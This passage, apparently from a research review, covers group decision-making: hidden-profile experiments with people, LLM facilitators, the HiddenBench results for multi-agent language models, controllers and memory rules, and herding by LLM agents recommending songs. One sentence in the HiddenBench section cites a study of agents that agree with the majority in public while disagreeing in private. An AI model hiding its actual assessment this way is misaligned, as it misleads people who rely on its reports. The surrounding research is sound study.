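When people speak one after another in a single group, they neither answer privately first nor split into separate groups, so an early mistake can spread to everyone who speaks later. In separate groups, a persuasive but mistaken person can mislead at most four others, and the remaining groups can offset the error.

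The questions in Buenos Aires had numerical answers that people could average, and nobody had a reason to mislead the group. Errors have less scope to cancel in a yes-or-no verdict, and separate groups won't help if they all receive the same misleading evidence and believe it. It is therefore uncertain how far the result applies to people who judge AI systems. Carro and colleagues cite the Buenos Aires study as part of the evidence that small groups can be wise, to explain why they had panels of three or four people judge AI debates. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, also cites the study, but lists as an open problem whether people should discuss AI output before rating it.

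The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, also starts with private answers. Experts respond separately to a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and then revise their own in one or more further rounds. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* did not test Delphi itself, but it supports having people answer privately first. It reports that groups choosing between options by vote become more accurate when members can revise their votes after seeing others' independent votes, but less accurate when members see others' votes without first casting an independent one. Delphi's anonymity also makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but it rules out the face-to-face argument that helped the groups in Buenos Aires.

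## The hidden-profile experiments with human groups

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied groups whose members had read different information, unlike jurors, who hear the same trial, or FDA committee members, who see the same presentations. They suspected that discussion would fail when a group needs it most, which is when each member's share of the facts points to the wrong choice.

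### A student election with 48 facts

Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. They described each candidate with 16 facts, such as grades, hobbies and views on dormitory visiting hours. They used other students' ratings of such facts to make candidate A the best. A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

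In the full-information condition, everyone read all 48 facts. In the other groups, each of the four members read only 30, but together they had all 48. In one version, the facts each member read favored B. Each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, a different two for each member. Each also read all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. Another version hid A's good points in the same way, but two members read descriptions that favored B over C and the other two read descriptions that favored C over B. Stasser and Titus thought the resulting disagreement might push members to share what they had read and discover A's strengths.

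The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have read different facts. Each student privately named a favorite and handed the descriptions back, so the groups had to talk from memory.

| Condition | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A | Members preferring A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all the facts | 67% | 83% (15 of 18) | 85% |
| Facts split, most members favor B | 25% | 24% (5 of 21) | 20% |
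| Facts split, support divided between B and C | 21% | 12% (2 of 17) | 17% |

Discussion mostly strengthened the views members already held. Across all conditions, 47 groups began with one candidate who had more supporters than any other, and that candidate won in 43 of them. Disagreement between supporters of B and C didn't help groups choose A. All seven groups that chose A when the facts were split among members included at least two people who favored A from the start.

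Before and after the discussion, Stasser and Titus also asked the students to write down what they remembered. In the groups with split facts, members remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, which most of them had already read. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

"Best" here means only that other students rated the option highest, and a third of the participants who had all the facts still preferred B or C. The groups with split facts should therefore be compared with the 83% in the full-information condition, not with a perfect score.

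### Sixty-five studies combined

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from the following 25 years. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, report its main result, that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Meta-analyses usually express such comparisons as odds ratios. If the eightfold figure is an odds ratio, groups that would succeed 80% of the time with full information would succeed about 33% of the time with a hidden profile.

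Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, give two more of its results. The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with information coverage, meaning how much of the unshared information members brought out, but at only 0.25 with discussion focus, meaning how much of the discussion was about unshared information. Squaring these correlations shows that coverage accounts for roughly 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus for roughly 6%. A group can apparently spend a lot of time on shared facts without much harm, provided the unshared ones come out at some point. The correlations don't prove that coverage causes good decisions, since more capable groups may both share more and choose better.

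Jarrett (2009) reports in *How to improve group decision making* that an earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups found that groups spent most of their time on information that members already shared. Groups also performed better on problems with a correct answer than on questions that called for a consensus opinion, as the student election did.

### Why unshared facts stay out of the discussion

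Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each of four members mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. An unshared fact then comes up 30% of the time. A shared fact stays out only if all four fail to mention it, so the chance that it comes up is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

With these chances, a discussion in the version of the election that favored B would mention, on average, about three of A's four bad points but only 2.4 of its eight good ones. It would mention about three of B's four good points and 1.2 of its four bad ones. The discussion would therefore make B look better than A, even though no member had slanted anything.

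Stasser and Titus called their account the biased sampling model. It also includes a bias toward facts that support a member's preferred candidate, because members remember those facts more easily and expect one another to argue for the candidate they prefer. The election experiment can't separate the two biases, because B's good points were widely known and also supported the candidate most members preferred.

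In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and the experimenters divided the other half among them. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

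The same arithmetic shows that adding people makes the imbalance worse. With eight members, a shared fact comes up 94% of the time, while a fact known to one person still comes up only 30% of the time. Getting everyone to say more reduces the imbalance. If each of the four members mentions 76% of what they know, unshared facts come up 76% of the time and shared ones almost always, so the gap falls from 46 percentage points to 24. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) likewise concludes that the main problem in group discussion is that members pool too little information, not that they favor shared information.

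### Why a group can hear a fact and still ignore it

Some groups mention the unshared facts and still choose badly. In 1993 Gigone and Hastie described the common-knowledge effect. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the effect as information carrying more weight in a group's judgment when more members hold it.

Shared facts can outweigh unshared ones before anyone speaks. Suppose four people each rate a candidate out of 100, and the group takes the average. A fact that takes 20 points off a rating lowers the average by 20 if everyone knows it, but by only 5 if one person does. Discussion could remove the difference if that person mentioned the fact and the other three lowered their ratings too. But people tend to start from their existing ratings, and the shared fact has already lowered all four of those.

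Repetition adds to the problem, and people failed to correct for it in the research on cascades too. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that group members are more likely to repeat shared arguments than unshared ones. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek, in which people were more likely to switch from the worse option to the better one when nobody repeated the shared information.

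Groups may also treat the decision as a negotiation between their members' first preferences. Once everyone knows who supports whom, they can decide by counting supporters or bargaining, and they have less need of the facts. The leading candidate won 43 of 47 elections, which fits this account but would also fit a discussion that brought out more facts in that candidate's favor.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt separated the two explanations in 2010 by controlling what participants were told about other members' preferences. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, some participants received reports of the preferences of group members who didn't exist. Among participants who saw no preferences, 61% found the best option, compared with 28% of those who saw them. Seeing the preferences did harm even when one invented member preferred the best option. Bargaining can't explain this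 result because participants had nobody to bargain with, so knowing the preferences must have changed how they dealt with the facts.

Another experiment used real groups that met face to face. When members had to exchange facts before revealing their preferences, 40% of the groups found the best option, compared with 7% when members revealed their preferences first.

Members also reward one another for saying agreeable things. In a 2014 experiment by Mojzisch and colleagues, participants exchanged information with a fictitious partner and judged the partner more favorably for mentioning facts that supported their own preference. Participants who got praise for supplying such facts then supplied more of them. A member who holds a fact that contradicts the others' preference therefore has a social reason to leave it out.

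The last cause is that individual members discount facts that contradict their own first preference. Psychologists call this the individual preference effect. A student who has already chosen B may, on hearing one of A's good points, find it doubtful or unimportant, even though they would have given it full weight if it had been in the original description. Researchers can isolate this effect by studying people who decide alone, which rules out bargaining and unequal speaking time. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* combines nine studies of individual decisions.

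According to Nicholson and colleagues, Faulmüller and colleagues calculated in 2010 that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly. A year later, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt similarly concluded that groups sometimes failed even when nothing had gone wrong in the group process.

Group members probably discount unshared facts more than shared ones, because only the person who holds an unshared fact can vouch for it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, cite research showing that people find information more persuasive when other members corroborate it.

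### Remedies for human groups

Some of the clearest evidence supports delaying verdicts. Putting facts before preferences raised the success rate from 7% to 40% in the face-to-face experiment, which supports the FDA research's advice to hold back judgments until the vote. But most groups that followed this order still failed. Members can still form a private preference while they read, and may then discount what they hear.

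According to the review by Nicholson and colleagues, several other changes have improved both the exchange of information and the final decision. In 1996 Hollingshead had groups rank all the options, which makes it harder to talk only about the favorite. In 1995 Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum made it clearer to group members which of them knew what. This addresses a problem in the faulty patch example, where Tova didn't know that her colleagues lacked her fact about dinars, and they didn't know to ask. Neither making groups larger nor holding them accountable to an outside audience helped.

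In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with a dissenting minority shared more information and made better decisions. In the student election, however, groups with conflicting preferences did no better than the rest. Their members disagreed over B and C, which gave them no particular reason to speak up for A. Dissent may help only if someone already leans toward the best option, as in the seven groups that chose A.

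Experimenters have also tried to create dissent by assigning people positions to defend. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues assigned each member of a three-person group one candidate to argue for and the other two to argue against. These groups discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups without assigned positions. According to Nicholson and colleagues, the groups' decisions were no better. One would expect this if members discount what they hear, because the procedure exposes them to more facts but doesn't make them more willing to use those facts.

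Another form of assigned dissent is the devil's advocate, who has to attack the group's preferred option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the shared information points more strongly to the wrong option.

A group can criticize its own choice without assigning anyone the role of critic. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups facing a hiring decision to imagine that their choice had turned out badly and to explain why. This improved both the exchange of information and the quality of the decision. Similarly, in a 2001 experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, groups with a norm of critical thinking outperformed groups with a norm of consensus.

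### Language models as facilitators

A human chair could apply many of these remedies, but most meetings have no trained facilitator. Córdova and colleagues tested whether a language model could facilitate instead. They recruited 414 people online and asked them, in 138 groups of three, to choose among three candidates for a faculty position.

Each candidate had ten qualities, rated average, good or exceptional. All three group members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and that they would earn a bonus only if all three voted for that candidate. They kept their information sheets during the discussion, unlike the students in 1985. Each member's sheet made a different candidate look best, so the members did not start out favoring the same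 wrong candidate.

A third of the groups chatted by text without help. In another third, a single AI facilitator wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. After new messages came in, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for helpfulness: summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate if agreement was forming too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message for that intervention. The model wasn't told the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best.

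Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 (32.6%) voted unanimously for the best candidate. In each of the two conditions with a facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did. Each kind of facilitator multiplied the odds of success by 2.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be small or very large.

How the facilitators helped is less clear. Groups without one mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, close to the 30% in the calculation above. Groups with a group facilitator mentioned 2.3, still well under half. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, not a significant increase, yet they succeeded as often as those with a group facilitator. Private facilitators cut the repetition of shared facts by about half, after allowing for how much each group said.

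Some of the improvement may have come from groups agreeing more often rather than using the evidence better. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. With either kind of facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high as without one. If two members had already found the best candidate, a facilitator who only helped them persuade the third would have turned a failure into a success. Córdova and colleagues similarly suggest that the private facilitators may have helped groups act on what one member had worked out.

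An earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), had a less encouraging result. Groups of five chose which of three invented cities should host an international sporting event. Each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30 facts. Most of the facts were minor and had to be weighed together. For each of 25 facts, fewer than 5% of raters considered it a dealbreaker. Córdova and colleagues report that facilitation by a language model led members to share more information but didn't reliably improve their decisions. The model did about as well as participants told to act as facilitators.

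Córdova and colleagues think their own facilitators may have done better because they targeted specific problems, such as agreeing too early. But the tasks also differed. The groups of three were counting exceptional ratings, so they knew what to do with a new fact. The groups of five were comparing cities and had to decide how much residents' complaints about noise should matter. Testing both kinds of facilitator on the same task would show which difference was responsible.

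### Is the task rigged?

Experimenters design hidden profiles so that groups will fail, and one could object that real committees rarely face anything like them. Stasser and Titus describe four ways to distribute seven facts favoring A and four favoring B among three people. In three of the four, members prefer A from the start, and the group can choose correctly by voting on first impressions. Discussion has to change people's minds only in the fourth, where each member knows three facts favoring A and all four favoring B. The failure rates in these experiments are therefore not estimates of how often real committees go wrong.

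A hidden profile requires shared facts that favor the wrong option, as well as information split among members. Suppose six equally important facts favor A and three favor B, and each of three members receives three of the nine at random. A member needs at least two of B's facts to prefer B, and at most one member can have that many, so the majority always prefers A. Imel and colleagues criticize the classic task because it ties how many members hold a fact to whether the fact is helpful. If the misleading facts were the rare ones, a group that concentrated on shared information would do well.

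Some real situations have this lopsided structure. A company that briefs a purchasing committee decides which facts every member hears and has good reason to choose flattering ones. Members then learn about problems separately, from a former customer or their own tests. The investigation of the September 11 attacks, which Córdova and colleagues cite, is a different case. The 9/11 Commission found that several agencies held clues to the plot but none had put them together. That was a serious failure to pool information, but it doesn't show that the facts known to all the agencies pointed to a wrong conclusion.

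Another objection is that students may not care about an invented election, or may reasonably value different qualities in a candidate. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* addressed both by giving members the same preferences over the options' characteristics and paying them according to the outcome. The groups still chose an inferior option most of the time.

Most of these experiments use groups of strangers, so they may exaggerate how often established teams fail to use unshared information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the critical clues were unshared. Their explanation is that strangers tended to combine their opinions, while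 people who knew each other pooled their information.

Groups also solve hidden profiles more often than the 1985 results might suggest. In the experiment by Sharika and colleagues, strangers in groups of three to six had up to 15 minutes to choose a candidate for a faculty position. They could use their own notes, and they knew that there was one right answer and that every attribute counted equally. Of the 44 groups in the analysis, 23 agreed on the best candidate. Before giving such tasks to AI agents, Li and colleagues tested three of them on people. Accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, a little over half of the way to the 60.4% achieved by people who had all the facts from the start.

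## Language models given split evidence: HiddenBench and later tests

Li and colleagues' HiddenBench has 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language-model agents, including the three tasks they gave to people. Across 15 models, agents that each held only some of the facts chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

### Four village leaders and a flood

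In one of the original tasks, four agents play the leaders of a village that must evacuate before heavy rain resumes. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails.

All four know the same seven facts, three of which describe the routes. The other four are that West City's hotels are ready with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, North Hill's school is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. On this evidence, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

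Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out West City. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. These two rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, where the driveway is still open. No agent can tell how much its own fact matters from that fact alone, just as Tova saw no reason to mention dinars.

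The agents vote privately, speak in turn for several rounds, and vote again. They are told to write messages of one or two sentences, but not that they have different facts. Accuracy is the share of individual agents who vote correctly, so a group can score 25% or 50% on a task.

On the three original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when it had every fact. Discussion therefore closed about 31% of the gap between the first and last of these scores, compared with 54% for groups of people. People pooled their facts better than the model did, although they did worse than the model when given every fact. The comparison is rough because only 24 groups of people took part.

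### Fifteen models on 65 tasks

Li and colleagues adapted five more tasks from published experiments on people and had GPT-4.1 write another 200. They kept 57 of those 200. In each, GPT-4.1 agents voting without discussion were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them.

The 30.1% average is no better than guessing. According to Imel and colleagues, 59 of the tasks have three options and six have four, so an agent choosing at random would be right about 33% of the time. Before discussion, the misleading shared facts kept every model's accuracy between 8% and 22%, and discussion raised the average to roughly chance.

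Scores also varied widely between models. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when given all the facts. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone poorly predicted how well its agents worked together. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell 75 points short of its own full-information score, and the GPT-5 models did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

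### Locating the fault

Li and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time, mostly using GPT-4.1 on the three original tasks.

| GPT-4.1 on the three original tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion, 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Agents told to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Agents told that their facts differ | 36.7% |
| Agents told to share all their information | 46.7% |
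| One agent of the four told to dissent | 49.2% |
| Single agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

The drop in accuracy from 15 rounds to 20 could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that more rounds would bring GPT-4.1 agents to the accuracy of a single informed agent. Telling the agents to share everything doubled their accuracy but still left it far below that level.

A dissenting agent helped GPT-4.1 about as much, but it cut the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that an assigned opponent disrupts a group that is already pooling its facts. No single number of dissenters was best for all five models they tested.

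Larger groups did worse, though unevenly. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four, 18.0% in groups of five, 28.3% in groups of six and 2.3% in groups of seven. Each group size had its own tasks, and there were only five for each size above four. There is also reason to expect a decline, because the instructions for writing new tasks required that every private fact be necessary. If each private fact has an independent 80% chance of being shared, a group of three will share all three facts 51% of the time, but a group of seven will share all seven only 21% of the time.

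To find out whether agents fail to state facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues ran two further tests on 18 tasks. In one, they attached each agent's complete list of facts to its first message. In the other, they added a secretary agent, which summarized in every round what the other agents had disclosed.

| 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
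| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Forced disclosure of all facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forcing the agents to disclose their facts almost eliminated the failure, so they could combine the facts once they saw them. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at bringing the facts out. A secretary can summarize only what the agents have said, which would explain why GPT-4.1 gained so little. Gemini's large gain suggests that its agents had stated useful facts and then overlooked them, or that the summaries prompted them to say more.

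The transcripts fit this diagnosis. Agents from the better models said when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew, while agents from the weaker models agreed on East Town before the private facts had come up. Such agreement may not be sincere. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) also uses HiddenBench, to study agents that agree with the majority in public but disagree in private.

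A small change in procedure had much of the effect of forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

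These gains may be exaggerated, because the ordinary discussions went unusually badly. GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% over all 58 four-agent tasks but 3.7% on these 18, and Li and colleagues had picked 15 of those 18 at random. Still, 80.0% is a large improvement even over 32.1%.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Several features of HiddenBench make failure more likely. Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ, which is realistic for some meetings but not for a team of specialists who know why they were brought together. *CollabSim* (2026), another test environment for AI agents, warns its agents that other participants may hold information they lack. HiddenBench's tests of rounds and prompts used only three tasks and one 2025 model. The same model wrote and filtered most of the benchmark's tasks, and the filter selected tasks in which its agents started out wrong.

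The request for short messages is another possible cause, since an agent with eight facts and only two sentences to share them in has to leave most of them out. Imel and colleagues tested this with two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They had a separate copy of the model read each discussion and choose an option. Asking agents for a full, careful reply made no clear difference to that copy's accuracy, although the original request for brevity stayed in place.

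Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending an option raised the reader's accuracy from 30.8% to 55.9% with Llama. With Qwen, accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance. Telling Llama agents only to hold back their recommendations raised accuracy by less than 10 points, so the request for evidence seems to have mattered more than the delay. Human groups had also done better when they exchanged facts before preferences.

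Newer models still fail in ordinary discussion. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with 12 models. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, chose correctly 43.1% of the time when the agents simply took turns, and 95.4% of the time when every agent had all the facts.

Imel and colleagues found a similar gap with the newer but smaller DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The majority was right in 24.6% of its discussions, whereas the same model was right 89.7% of the time when given all the facts. Only 1.7% of the private facts appeared in full in any message. That count misses paraphrases, so the agents must have conveyed somewhat more. Even so, a reader given the transcript was right less often (25.6%) than a reader given only the question and the options (35.9%). Imel and colleagues had turned off the model's extended reasoning, and a model might share more with it on.

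### When honest reports lose the answer

HiddenBench traces the failure to facts that agents never state. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a more general scheme with three points where evidence can be lost. The form of the message may be unable to carry the evidence, the sender may leave it out, or the reader may fail to use it.

In their example of a message that can't convey the evidence, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the type ordered gives no clue to the type delivered. If asked how likely the two are to match, each agent honestly answers 50%, whichever type it has seen. A manager who receives both estimates learns nothing about whether the connectors match, but would know for certain if told the two types.

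In the urn game, stating probabilities instead of only verdicts prevented cascades. This worked because each ball is evidence on its own, whereas a connector is informative only when combined with the other connector, as with Samir's rounding and Tova's dinars. A review panel whose members passed on only their confidence scores could therefore lose such evidence, even if every score were accurate.

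Probabilities are enough when the private signals are independent given the answer. Suppose a shared inspection favors a fault in a machine by 3 to 1, and each of three agents has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, so that one reading is worth 7 to 3. Two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't. The agents then report odds of 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7. Multiplying these gives 63 to 1, but that counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by its odds twice gives the right answer:

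(7/1 × 7/1 × 9/7) / (3 × 3) = 7/1

Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models reported their probabilities so exactly that this method recovered the correct odds in all 32 versions of the machine task. Chu and Shen then tried a harder version of the connector task, in which the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible under the task's rules. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a model, the model got all 60 cases right.

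To test how a sender chooses evidence, Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries that say whether a code requires service. The agent with the manual could send only 64 tokens (word fragments), too few to copy out the longer tables in full. When it sent what fitted without knowing the code, the agent with the code was right in 74 of 100 cases. When that agent first asked about its code, it was right in all 100. Asking no longer helped once the experimenters compressed the table to fit into one message.

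Asking also works only if an agent realizes it should ask. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, although the task was built around the code. A HiddenBench agent has a harder problem because it doesn't know that any information is missing.

A model can also receive evidence and fail to use it correctly. When Chu and Shen sent a compressed table of 1,024 entries in full, the larger Qwen model read off the correct entry in 22 of 25 cases. With a reasoning limit eight times as large, it was right in all 25.

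### Agents that gather the data and still get it wrong

Failures to use evidence are more common when agents have to combine many pieces. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as sorting a list or finding its largest number, among groups of 2 to 100 agents. The instructions explained the task and how to communicate, but DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open models, succeeded only 36.9% of the time.

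The difficulty of the calculations doesn't explain this. A single agent running another of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 80% of the hardest kind of task at the smallest size when it had all the data, while a pair of agents, each with half the data, solved 41%. At the size meant for 50 agents, the single agent solved 26.7% and the group solved none.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but can't integrate what they learn. Their logs only partly support this. In 37.2% of the runs they classified, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others, in one case after contacting 28 of 100. These agents failed to collect evidence, much like those that agreed early in HiddenBench. In 28.6% of runs, agents had received all the data and still miscalculated, in one case answering 619 instead of 620. Some runs showed more than one kind of failure.

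HiddenBench agents rarely face this second difficulty, because four short facts are easy to combine once they have been shared. Forced disclosure would probably help much less on a problem with hundreds of facts.

### Controllers that ask for missing facts

Babu and colleagues added a controller, a program that decides who speaks next and what to ask, to HiddenBench discussions. After each message, every agent reports how likely each option is to be correct. From these reports and the transcript, the controller estimates how uncertain and divided the agents are, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group is agreeing too early. It then requests a challenge to the leading option, an explanation of a disagreement, a fact nobody has mentioned, or a contribution from an agent who has said little. The controller isn't given the correct answer and supplies no evidence of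 its own.

Before a request takes effect, the system generates the message that each possible request would produce and scores the discussion that would result. It overrules the controller if the controller's choice scores too far below the best one. Babu and colleagues use earlier discussions to set the permitted shortfall, in a way that guarantees how often the controller's choices will stay within it. The guarantee applies to the score, which rewards new evidence and agreement and penalizes repetition, and not to how often the group will be right.

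A controller that followed simple fixed rules did best. Groups using it chose correctly 83% of the time on average across the 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns and 70% when every agent had all the facts but couldn't discuss them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy reached 100%. Removing the controller's request to quiet agents lowered accuracy most, and removing its request for new facts also lowered it substantially. Removing its challenges to the leading option mattered less. This is what one would expect if the main problem is that agents leave facts unstated.

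However, the comparison with ordinary discussion is not quite fair. An agent asked for a fact that nobody has mentioned learns that the others lack something it knows, which agents that simply took turns never learned. The two sets of results may also come from different tasks. Almost all the controllers' scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 45, whereas the scores for ordinary discussion fit the full set of 65. Neither problem is likely to explain a 57-point difference, but the true benefit could be smaller.

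### Which facts survive a short memory

A fact an agent has stated can still be lost if a system compresses the discussion before another model decides. Imel and colleagues compared rules for choosing what to keep. On HiddenBench, they had the agents recite every fact, then gave the deciding model, Qwen2.5-7B, a memory too short to hold all of them. The model decided correctly 88.2% of the time when the memory kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated, compared with 51.3% when it held a summary the model wrote itself.

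Any hidden profile favors that rule, so Imel and colleagues built a second set of tasks, CrossProfile, in which they could vary who held which facts without changing the wording. Each of its 60 decisions has five facts that support the right option, three true facts that support a competing option, and four irrelevant facts. For each kind of fact, either every agent holds all the facts of that kind or each fact is held by only one agent.

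Keeping the rarest facts worked 64.0% of the time on average across all these arrangements, no better than keeping facts at random (64.5%). It worked more than 90% of the time when the supporting facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but 22% to 35% of the time in the reverse arrangement.

Keeping the facts most relevant to the decision did better on average (72.6%), but it could still favor the wrong option. In one task, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier by price, electrical safety and speed of repair. The wrong supplier has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. The inspections are relevant, but a memory that keeps them and drops the repair calls favors the wrong supplier, even though everything in it is true. In the classic hidden profile, selecting by relevance was 22 points less accurate than keeping the rarest facts, and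 replacing the model's judgments of relevance with perfect ones didn't help.

Qwen's accuracy depended on the balance of the facts that remained. It chose correctly 13.5% of the time when the kept facts favored the wrong option by two, and 96.2% of the time when they favored the right option by four or more. A rule for keeping facts cannot target that balance directly, because that would require knowing the right answer in advance.

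The deciding model could also choose wrongly when its memory contained every fact. Each line in the memory began with a label naming the agents who had stated the fact, and models gave more weight to facts with more names, a version of the common-knowledge effect in human groups. In the classic hidden profile, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 72.8% of the time with the labels and 97.2% without them. But when the supporting facts were the shared ones, removing the labels made Qwen about 11 points less accurate. In CrossProfile, the number of names was not evidence, because the experimenters had given the same fact to everyone. If four agents had each checked a fact for themselves, their agreement would be evidence, and removing the labels would discard it.

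## Language models choosing in sequence: popularity counts and private signals

HiddenBench agents could discuss their evidence, but models in automated systems often see only what earlier models chose, much like players in the urn game. The results of experiments on this situation seem to conflict. Models recommending songs followed the crowd far more than people had, while models trading a simulated asset hardly followed it.

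### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment on how songs become hits. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands online and divided participants among nine separate copies of the market, called worlds. In eight worlds, participants saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, the independent world, they saw no counts. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so if a song succeeded in one and failed in another, the difference was largely due to chance and early choices.

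The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a randomly arranged grid. The second time, the worlds with counts showed the songs in a list with the most downloaded at the top. Both times the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and the ordered list strengthened both effects.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and used only their titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favorite genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

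Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents each that displayed recommendation counts. Eight of the 16 listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, p(i), with its share in the independent world, q(i):

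D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. If agents choosing alone spread their recommendations evenly over all 48 songs, and agents who saw counts spread theirs evenly over only 12, it would be ln 4, or about 1.4. The other measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same kind of influence.

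### How far the counts moved the models

Every model diverged from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people did under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. The multiple is smaller under strong influence because people followed the counts much more when popular songs came first. Twelve of the 13 models also diverged more under strong influence than under weak influence.

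Under strong influence, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. When Hashemi and colleagues split the independent agents into random halves, the difference was only 0.3 points.

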